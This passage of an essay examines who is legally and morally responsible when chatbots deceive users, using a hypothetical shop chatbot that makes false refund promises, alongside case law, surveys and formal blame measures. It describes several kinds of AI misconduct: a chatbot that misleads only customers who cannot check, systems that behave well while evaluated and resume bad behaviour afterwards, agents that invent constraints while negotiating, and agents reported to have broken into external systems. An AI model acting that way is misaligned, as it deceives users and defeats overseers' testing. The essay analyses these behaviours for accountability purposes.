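The second excuse is partly true. If the false promise was a side effect, nobody aimed at it, and aiming at it would have been worse. But people chose the training data, the reward, the tests and the release date. Matthias himself describes a similar choice in a system for diagnosing lung cancer. The programmers made it very unlikely that the system would miss a cancer, and accepted that it would more often find one in a healthy patient. They chose this balance, even though each false alarm was a by-product. Matthias thinks they chose correctly and aren't to blame, provided that the system's limits are clearly known beforehand. A shop that tolerates false promises to avoid gloomy answers has made the same kind of decision, with much less justification.

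The excuses also contradict each other, because a promise the chatbot decided to make was not a meaningless side effect. A company might still tell an angry customer that the chatbot made its own decision, then tell a regulator who asks whether the system is dangerous that the promise was a meaningless side effect. Either excuse can accurately describe how the system works, but blame depends on which human choice would have prevented the promise and what the person who made that choice could have known.

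### Whom people blame

For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom reported receiving deceptive answers. When asked who was responsible for misleading output, 50% chose the designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. The researchers then interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. Nine stressed that ChatGPT has no consciousness and so doesn't deceive on purpose. One of them said, "I take it as incompetence." Eight interviewees held the developers responsible, five the company that runs the service and four the users, with some naming more than one.

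Most of these respondents seem to have separated responsibility from intent. But the survey counted outdated and oversimplified answers as deceptive, and the percentages don't show whether respondents took "responsible" to mean at fault, answerable or in charge of fixing the problem.

Researchers can vary the facts of a case and measure how blame changes. Markus Kneer reported in 2021 that people were about as willing to say that a robot had lied, and to blame it, as they were with a human. In another experiment that year, Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same agricultural decision. Results from other settings are also mixed.

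*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which someone loses money because an AI system or a person hacks bank accounts, then rated how much each party was to blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings from two of the experiments.

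| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User asks the AI for money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders a person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks a person for money, and they choose to hack | 94 | 25 |

Participants blamed whoever chose the crime, but they were harder on humans. A person who hacked on an AI's orders got a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that hacked on a person's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI was less free to refuse. By analogy, most people would probably blame the managers in the instruction case and divide the blame more evenly in the concealment case. The analogy is loose because hacking a bank is a crime and participants were told plainly who had chosen what, which is the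 hardest thing to establish about a real chatbot.

Another of their experiments added the developer. In one version, the developer had learned from testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer's blame about the same in both, although knowing of a danger and ignoring it is usually worse than failing to look. They may have thought that skipping the tests was just as bad. But the user also ordered the hacking in one version and only asked for money in the other, which could have affected the ratings. Adding the developer lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

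These judgements matter in practice because courts often rely on common sense to decide questions of causation, as Carro and Lagnado point out, and a company has to deal with the public's anger whether or not it is fair. But a majority can blame the wrong party, and its verdict can depend on details that should make no difference. In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, yet the average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28.

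## When does the law require intent?

If the headphone customer sues the shop, what she has to prove depends on the kind of claim she brings. For fraud, she must prove something about what the shop knew or believed. For negligence, it is enough to show that the shop was careless. Consumer-protection law often requires only that a statement was likely to mislead, and product liability only that a product was defective. She could therefore lose one kind of claim and win another over the same false promise.

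### Fraud and deceit

The leading English case on deceit is *Derry v Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. A tramway company's directors had advertised that it had the right to use steam power. They expected the government to consent, but it later refused. The Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it is true, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. The directors had believed what they wrote, so they were not liable for deceit, however careless they had been. American law takes a similar approach.

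Here, "recklessly" describes someone who vouches for a claim without any real belief in it, which differs from the word's meaning in the Model Penal Code. Michael would qualify, because he had no idea whether the bridge was safe. Courts look for this state of mind in a person, so a chatbot's indifference to the truth is not enough. In the stale-data case, the shop's managers honestly believed that the chatbot gave correct answers. In the instruction case, they may well have known that customers would be misled. In the approval case, a manager who had seen the false promises and left the chatbot running could hardly claim to believe them.

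If a salesman lies about refunds, his employer usually has to pay. As Gervais and Nay note, American agency law makes a principal liable for fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations by an agent who appears to have authority. But liability for fraud under that rule presupposes an agent who committed it. In the concealment case, the chatbot isn't a legal person, and nobody at the shop knew what it was doing. On a strict reading, the shop therefore avoids a fraud claim that it could face if a salesman had done the same thing. The customer could still sue for negligence, but intentional wrongs generally bring broader liability, fewer defences and sometimes punitive damages.

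### Reasonable care and *Walters v. OpenAI*

Defamation law in Georgia requires at least negligence, so a court there had an early chance to consider how careful a developer must be about hallucinations. The journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the complaint that he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it had no internet access, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary saying that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false.

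Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory output from a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason decided it for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could invent things and had seen several warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also admitted that the output did him no harm.

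Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the standard for fault was the care a reasonable publisher would take, with the skill and experience typical of the profession. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, and he didn't rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing errors. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make false statements. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it was, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

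Because Walters was a public figure, he also needed clear and convincing evidence of *actual malice*. In defamation law, this means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false, not that it acted out of spite. Walters had failed to prove negligence, so he couldn't prove actual malice either.

The judge was right that knowing a model makes mistakes is different from being careless about a particular mistake. But this argument protects a developer less once the developer knows where the mistakes occur. A shop that has logged complaints about false promises on opened headphones is in a worse position than OpenAI was, because it knows which question to test and which answer to correct.

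*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns against drawing broad conclusions from a claim as weak as Walters's. It also says that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because a company that large practically sets the standard it has to meet. Disclaimers are another problem, because if a general warning were always enough to avoid liability, almost nobody could win a claim about a hallucination. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters's lawyers compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who passes on stories while admitting they may not be true.

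In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that such warnings will keep their force as people come to trust AI systems more. She thinks an English claimant would also struggle on Walters's facts, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and the only reader didn't believe the accusation. The headphone customer would have a much stronger claim because she believed the chatbot and lost money as a result, as did Jake Moffatt, who won his claim against Air Canada.

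Courts sometimes treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs. In a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the approval chatbot makes 50 false promises a month and each costs a customer $60. The expected loss is $3,000, so a shop that could prevent it for $1,500 a month would be negligent if it didn't. The shop might still lose money by paying for the repair, if the promises cost it only $800 a month in complaints. Its own accounts leave out most of what customers lose, and the negligence standard puts that loss back in. Neither side of the formula depends on whether the shop wanted anyone to believe the promise.

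### Likely to mislead

Consumer-protection law often doesn't require proof of intent or even carelessness. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator doesn't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the practice only has to be likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. Even accurate information can break the rule if its presentation misleads, so a chatbot that misleads consumers with true statements could be unlawful.

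An EU case resembles the stale-data case. A Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong dates for his billing period, and as a result he paid for two services at once. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was a misleading commercial practice, even though the error was unintentional, it affected only one customer, and he could have found the correct dates himself.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. Jones Walker expects chatbots to attract scrutiny under Section 5 when their design misleads users or omits important information about their limitations or incentives. That could include a chatbot whose training rewarded it for ending conversations quickly.

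Section 5 has an easier standard of proof, but the customer can't sue under it herself because only the Commission can enforce it. Many states have similar laws that allow private claims. Legislators can also allow private claims over particular practices, as Washington State did in HB 2225, a chatbot law that its governor signed in March 2026. According to Jones Walker, the law lets people sue over breaches of its transparency and safety requirements, and it targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as imitating a romantic relationship with a minor. When a statute names a technique, claimants don't have to argue as much about what the designers wanted, although they could still have to argue about it to show that a technique was "manipulative".

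### Defective products

A claim for a defective product depends on the condition of the product. American courts long refused to allow such claims over software, which they treated as information. Gervais and Nay cite a case in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. Gervais and Nay think courts are moving towards a different view of software that shapes behaviour. In 2021 the same court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was driving. The claim concerned the design of the filter, not the content of anyone's messages. A chatbot could similarly be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

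Gervais and Nay go further and treat deliberate design choices as a substitute for intent. If a company programs a chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it, and the chatbot does so by exploiting lonely people, they regard the harm as the design goal successfully carried out. This view is too simple for the same reason as Jones Walker's remark about flattery. Product liability doesn't need the stronger claim, because it is enough that the risk was foreseeable and a safer design was available.

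The EU has rewritten its rules on defective products. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to bring their national laws into line. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release. The injured person doesn't have to prove fault. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one once the injured person shows that it is likely.

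None of this helps the headphone customer, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money spent because of a false promise. It may not cover all dangerous advice either, because it doesn't count information as a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the old rules that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A company whose chatbot gives similar advice will probably cite that case. But the two situations seem different, because a chatbot's software produces the mistake itself, while a newspaper only prints a columnist's mistake.

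A manufacturer can normally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but the directive lets member states restrict this defence under certain conditions, so national laws may also differ here. The defence would be weak for sycophancy in any country because so much research on the problem is already public.

The Commission had planned a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025, not in early 2024 as Gervais and Nay state. Commission guidelines published on 4 February 2025 still list the directive as a proposal. Without the directive, claimants who rely on fault have to use each country's ordinary rules.

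California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This doesn't make the defendant automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. For example, a company that could not have predicted the concealment chatbot's behaviour could still raise that in its defence.

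### "Purposefully" in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation, but it seems unclear whether the prohibition requires intent. It applies to AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate, but "or the effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary.

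One can reconcile the two by requiring purpose for the technique but only an effect for the result. Suppose a company deliberately makes its companion chatbot act hurt when users leave, and some users then give up their jobs to stay with it. The company chose the technique purposefully, even though it never wanted that result. On this reading, a person must still have chosen the technique, so the ban would not cover behavior that a chatbot learned from users' ratings.

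The European Commission's guidelines interpret the sentence more broadly. They list subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as three alternatives, so "purposefully" doesn't apply to deception. A purposefully manipulative technique is one that is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so. The aim doesn't have to be a person's. A system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples, or because manipulation earns good ratings during RLHF. It may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance on the task it was built for. The guidelines give the example of a system that detects that it is being evaluated, stops its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

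They treat other falsehoods more leniently. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harms. A system that incidentally hallucinates may also fall outside it, particularly if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

This is close to the difference between functional deception, such as the approval chatbot's promises, and error, such as the stale-data chatbot's wrong answer. But the exemption also depends on warnings and safeguards, which have nothing to do with how the falsehood arose. That makes little sense as a definition of deception, but it makes more sense as regulation because it gives providers a reason to take precautions even when they can't tell what their system has learned.

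The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain its purpose, treat the intention to harm separately from the intention to distort behaviour. Under recital 29, a provider or deployer doesn't have to intend significant harm. Under the same recital, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system. In the Commission's example, a provider can't be expected to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in his private life.

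A good argument against the Commission's reading is that the word "purposefully" adds very little if a technique can be purposefully manipulative when no human had that purpose. The guidelines themselves recommend interpreting the prohibitions narrowly, because breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice could still decide that the prohibition applies only if a person chose the technique.

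Most false refund promises fall outside the ban on either reading, because the harm is too small. The number of people affected is relevant, but the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so a loss of $60 each might not be enough even across a million customers. A wellness chatbot that urges users to exercise without rest or water is a clearer case, because some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer heart attacks. If the provider has taken no measures to prevent this, the guidelines would apply the ban even if the provider intended neither the advice nor the harm.

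What a provider learns later can also affect whether it breaks the law. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation. According to the guidelines, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them. But a provider that knows its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing about it, should count as exploiting them.

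### Risky agents or imputed intent

The Commission's approach still leaves the loophole in fraud law open. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address the general problem in their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, which compares AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. The law deals with such agents either by ascribing an intention to them or by holding someone to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Neither method requires a judge to decide whether the program has a mind. In the concealment case, a judge could ask whether a reasonable shop would have let a chatbot with that training answer customers unsupervised.

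This is simple, and it directs attention to people who can change their behaviour. But a reasonableness standard can treat very different wrongs alike. A shop might be equally careless in using an outdated chatbot and in using one that misleads only customers who can't check. The second chatbot is worse because it defeats the precautions that customers and testers would normally take. Proving carelessness also doesn't satisfy a rule that requires fraud. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the law should ascribe an intention in such a case, but a judge would then need to know when to do so.

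Gervais and Nay try to supply the test. They argue that legal intent has never been a report on someone's inner state. Courts enforce a contract on the basis of what a person's words and conduct conveyed, even if he was privately joking. They therefore propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people behind it responsible, after considering five factors:

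- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether it operates in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people

Their evidence for the first two comes from two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a server with a login system while the researchers' software introduced faults such as missing files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never changed its goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that a company that gives an agent a broad mandate should bear the risk of such tactics, as it would with a human negotiator.

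Gervais and Nay seem to adequately answer the possible objection that attributing intent to an AI system effectively makes it a legal person. They argue that a court would attribute intent for one legal purpose at a time, the human principal would remain responsible, and the system would gain no rights.

A bigger problem is that the factors are not signs of intent. Opacity and a high-risk setting are good reasons to make a company pay, but they don't show that a system meant to deceive. A hospital chatbot that repeats outdated advice is opaque, invites trust and serves vulnerable people, but it has no aim that the false advice would further. Persistence doesn't indicate deception either, since an honest agent also sticks to its goal. Ward and colleagues' test checks whether a system's answer depends on what the listener will believe. This would matter most in a fraud case, but the factors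 leave it out.

The experiments are also weaker than they seem, because Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed them, ran them and did the first evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of machine autonomy, but it also means the results need an independent check.

The two positions are closer than Gervais and Nay suggest. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of denying that AI can have intentions, yet Ayres and Balkin also allow the law to ascribe intentions to it. The choice between the two positions makes no difference to most negligence claims, but it matters when a rule requires intent. A court could then reasonably impute intent to the shop if investigators had shown that the chatbot's false promises depended on what customers could check.

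### The guilty mind

A court should be much more reluctant to impute intent in a criminal trial, where the law normally requires a guilty mind. American wire fraud, for example, requires intent to defraud. In the concealment case, prosecutors might be able to prove a pattern of false promises without finding anyone who planned it. Gervais and Nay would not convict the chatbot instead.

They look instead at the decision to deploy the system. A company that releases an agent into finance or healthcare, aware that it may deceive people to reach its goals, could be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular deception. They argue that companies will find it harder to claim ignorance as evidence about such behaviour accumulates, and they would reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented. But a defendant may not know what researchers know. A manager who had never heard of the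 research might be only negligent, unless she had deliberately avoided finding out.

The offence must also be one that can be committed recklessly. Gervais and Nay suggest new offences for endangering people by deploying inadequately controlled AI, modelled on existing offences that require no actual harm. The Code's general endangerment offence covers only the risk of death or serious injury, so a legislature that wanted to include financial deception would have to write a broader one. Gervais and Nay warn that broad offences could discourage innovation, and think civil claims or regulatory penalties will often be more suitable.

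By autumn 2026 this had become a public argument about agents that act against their developers' wishes. In The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026), David McCabe reports that legal scholars expect existing law to be messy to apply. They say some cases would be clear, such as one in which a company's executives understood the risks that others had predicted for its models.

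Executives who understood a risk and ignored it may have been reckless, but whether that is enough depends on the charge. The main offences in the US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, require someone to have intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer without permission. A warning that agents might escape from a test could have made OpenAI aware of the danger before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it would not show that anyone at the company wanted them to break in.

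Treating the company as a single defendant doesn't fully solve this. American courts have sometimes convicted a corporation by combining what different employees knew. If one engineer knows that the agents can reach the internet and another knows that they attack whatever blocks their task, a court could treat the company as knowing both. Intent is harder to establish this way, because if no employee wanted the break-in, the court has no individual intentions to combine.

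## How is responsibility divided between developers, deployers and users?

A false refund promise often involves more than one company. The division of responsibility between the developer, the shop and the customer should depend on what each knew and controlled, and what each could have done to prevent the loss. For the developer and the shop, those facts depend heavily on how the promise came about.

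### What each party could have done

In the stale-data case, the developer couldn't know that one shop had changed its returns policy. It could only warn shops that the model's knowledge stops at a certain date and give them a place to enter current text. The shop knew about the change and could have pasted in the new policy in a few minutes, so most of the responsibility is the shop's. The developer would be mostly responsible if the shop had supplied the new policy and the developer's software had kept using the old one.

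In the approval case, responsibility depends largely on who trained the chatbot on ratings. If the developer trained it on ratings from many shops, the developer chose the reward, and no single shop could have seen what the chatbot was learning from it. The shop could still have checked each promise against its policy before the customer saw it. If the shop retrained the model itself, it also takes on the developer's responsibility. The customers who clicked the thumbs-up helped cause the problem, but they did not know they were training the chatbot to make false promises.

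In the instruction case, the managers could have prevented the harm by not writing the instruction. If they also wanted customers to believe something false, they are more to blame than anyone in the stale-data case. The developer has a smaller share of the responsibility, but it can probably make a model less willing to obey such an order, since not every model on KnownLieBench became much more dishonest when ordered to.

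In the concealment case, more responsibility falls on the developer, which rewarded the model for closing tickets and could have checked whether false promises closed them too. The shop may have tested the chatbot carefully and seen only correct answers, but it loses that excuse once customers who write by text message start to complain. It could also have put a link to the policy in every text message from the start.

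The cause makes much less difference to what the shop owes the customer. She dealt only with the shop, so she can reasonably expect it to put things right in all four cases. If the developer was mainly at fault, the shop can take that up with the developer afterwards.

### A measure of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to put numbers on such comparisons. They take what an agent did, *a*, and something else it could have done, *a′*, and ask how much *a′* would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome, according to what the agent believed beforehand. They then make a deduction for cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death. The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is

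δ × [N − (c(a′) − c(a))] / N

Here δ is the probability of the outcome under *a* minus its probability under *a′*, and c is the cost of each action. A negative difference in probability or cost counts as zero. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If the agent had several alternatives, the highest score is the one used.

Suppose the developer and the shop in the approval case both expect false promises in 8% of refund conversations. The developer could have tested the model more before release, and the shop could have checked each promise against its policy. Let N be 100, and let the cost of doing nothing be 0.

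| Party | Alternative | Risk falls to | Cost | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More testing | 2% | 20 | 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048 |
| Shop | Policy check | 1% | 5 | 0.07 × 0.95 = 0.0665 |

The shop is more blameworthy because its precaution was cheaper and would have worked better. Both scores are low because the risk was only 8% to begin with. The scores needn't add up to 1 because they are not shares of a total.

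The result also depends on choices that the theory leaves open. With N at 25 instead of 100, the developer's score falls to 0.012 and the shop's only to 0.056. If the developer's extra testing would have protected a hundred shops, one could also count the cost of that testing as 0.2 per shop, which would raise the developer's score to almost 0.06.

An agent's own beliefs are not always the right basis for judging responsibility. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe to drive. A doctor may think a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by what he would have believed if he had read it. We can apply the same test to a shop manager who ignored the developer's documentation.

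Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, sets a stricter condition, that an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent it. This condition excuses a shop that could have stopped the false promises with one line in the system prompt but had no way to work out which line, and that seems right. But without an exception for careless ignorance, it would also excuse a manager who never opened the documentation.

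Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's theory treats intent separately from blameworthiness. On their measure, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although he intended only to save the five. A high score therefore doesn't establish that anyone acted wrongly. The measure can also miss differences between wrongdoers. Suppose two shops skip the same cheap check, one because nobody thought of it and the other because false promises sell headphones. They can get the same score for the same risk, so we have to consider intent to see that the second shop behaved worse.

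### When neither could have prevented it alone

The measure gives strange results when many people contribute to a harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects that ten others will overfish anyway, so they all do, and the fish die out. Because no fisherman could have made much difference, each has a blameworthiness score close to 0, though the group is clearly to blame.

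Friedenberg and Halpern therefore also score the group, based on what its members could have achieved together and how hard it would have been for them to coordinate. The group's score is low if the fishermen had no common language, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. They divide the group's score among its members using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory based on how much each member adds to every possible group.

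With two parties, each one's share is the average of its score alone and what it adds to the other's score. Suppose that, in the approval case, adding the extra testing to the policy check would not have been worthwhile. The pair's best option is then the policy check alone, with a joint score of 0.0665. The shop scores 0.0665 alone and adds 0.0185 to the developer's 0.048, so its share is 0.0425. The developer scores 0.048 alone and adds nothing to the shop's score, so its share is 0.024.

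The method is most useful when each company can truthfully say that it could have done nothing alone. Suppose the developer could have found the false promises only if it had the shop's policy, and the shop could have stopped them only if the developer had retrained the model. Each would score 0 alone. If together they could have achieved a score of 0.06, each gets 0.03. This makes sense even for separate organisations, as long as they could reasonably have talked to each other.

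A party can also do its own job properly and still bear a share of the responsibility. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a bill fails because five members of a seven-person committee vote against it. One of the five gets a score of about 0.073, while a member who voted for the bill but could have put pressure on the others gets about 0.022. A shop is in a similar position if it gave its chatbot the right policy but never told the developer about the false promises.

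Some philosophers doubt that blame can always be divided like this. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine rather than from a separate share contributed by each. An agreeable model and a missing policy might combine in the same way to cause harm. The law often spares the injured person from having to divide the blame. Where defendants are *jointly and severally liable*, she can recover the whole sum from any one of them, who then has to pursue the others for their shares.

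### The deployer: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada concerned only the deployer, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal did not need to determine who had built the chatbot. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him inaccurate or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

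Air Canada's best argument was that the customer could have checked the chatbot's answer, which included a link to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal found that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot. It said Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada decision did not come from a court, so it is a modest precedent. It also fits some of the refund cases better than others. The shop in the stale-data case looks much like Air Canada, but a shop in the concealment case that had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence to a negligence claim.

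### The developer: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies built the model behind the companion app Character.AI and ran the app, so it was both developer and deployer. In 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after months of conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At this stage, a court takes the claimant's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The court held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. It also held that by releasing the app, the defendants had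 created a foreseeable risk that they could control, which was enough for a duty of care.

Users write many of the characters on the app, but Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. If that is right, a user who writes a short character description controls much less than the developer does, which is a reason to assign users less of the responsibility.

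Garcia sued Google too, as a supplier. She alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing hardware. The court held that this was enough to treat Google as the possible maker of a defective component. She also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just recklessness. The court accepted that Google's knowledge could be inferred from its alleged internal reports on the dangers of an earlier model. Google disputes its role, and a spokesperson said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that it did not create, design or manage the app or any component of it.

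In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, the defendants agreed to settle it, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the terms were not available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. The court therefore never decided who was responsible for Setzer's death, but its 2025 ruling is useful evidence of which claims can survive an early challenge.

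Two suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT users who died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, claimed that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide by endorsing his thoughts and failing to respond properly as the conversation moved towards self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility. On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who had died that February, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her to cut down the medication that controlled her severe epilepsy, hide this from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. Sen's article *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (3 November 2026) describes both suits and mentions no ruling in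 either.

OpenAI's point about the older version does little to settle whether the company was at fault. A newer model that handles such conversations better shows that a safer design is possible now. A court would need to know what OpenAI knew about the risk before Wan used the older version, and whether it could have made that version safer by then. Research on sycophancy makes the general risk easier to foresee, but as Sen notes, it doesn't prove that sycophancy caused her death.

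### The user: *Mata v. Avianca*

Courts sometimes hold the user responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the two men kept defending them after the court raised the problem. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 for acting in bad faith, though he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

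ChatGPT's errors were ordinary hallucinations, and a developer might share some blame for a product that invents court decisions so fluently. But the lawyers had a professional duty to check the cases, and could have done so in a few minutes using a legal database. Any blame on OpenAI wouldn't have reduced theirs by much, because they kept defending the citations after they had good reason to doubt them.

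Other users have far less control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that takes the impact of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators got much of the blame, although a light in the control room had led them to think a valve was closed when it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

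A shop could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose it has an employee approve 200 of the chatbot's replies an hour, or one every 18 seconds. When a false promise gets through, the records will show that he approved it. But he had neither the time to look up the policy nor the authority to slow down, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace. The lawyers in *Mata* had both time and authority, so the idea of a crumple zone doesn't apply to them.

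### Should users have to check?

Developers and deployers often ask users to verify what a chatbot tells them. This has some merit, because the user may be the only one who knows how much depends on the answer, and one quick check can catch an error whatever its cause. A customer about to spend $2,000 because of a refund promise has more reason to read the policy than one spending $20.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue against relying on users. They point out that companies design chatbots to sound confident and persuasive, then add a short disclaimer that leaves users to check the answers. They accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers for false citations, but fear that focusing on individual users draws attention away from companies and governments. Their evidence for this last point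 comes largely from debates about climate change, so it is only suggestive for AI.

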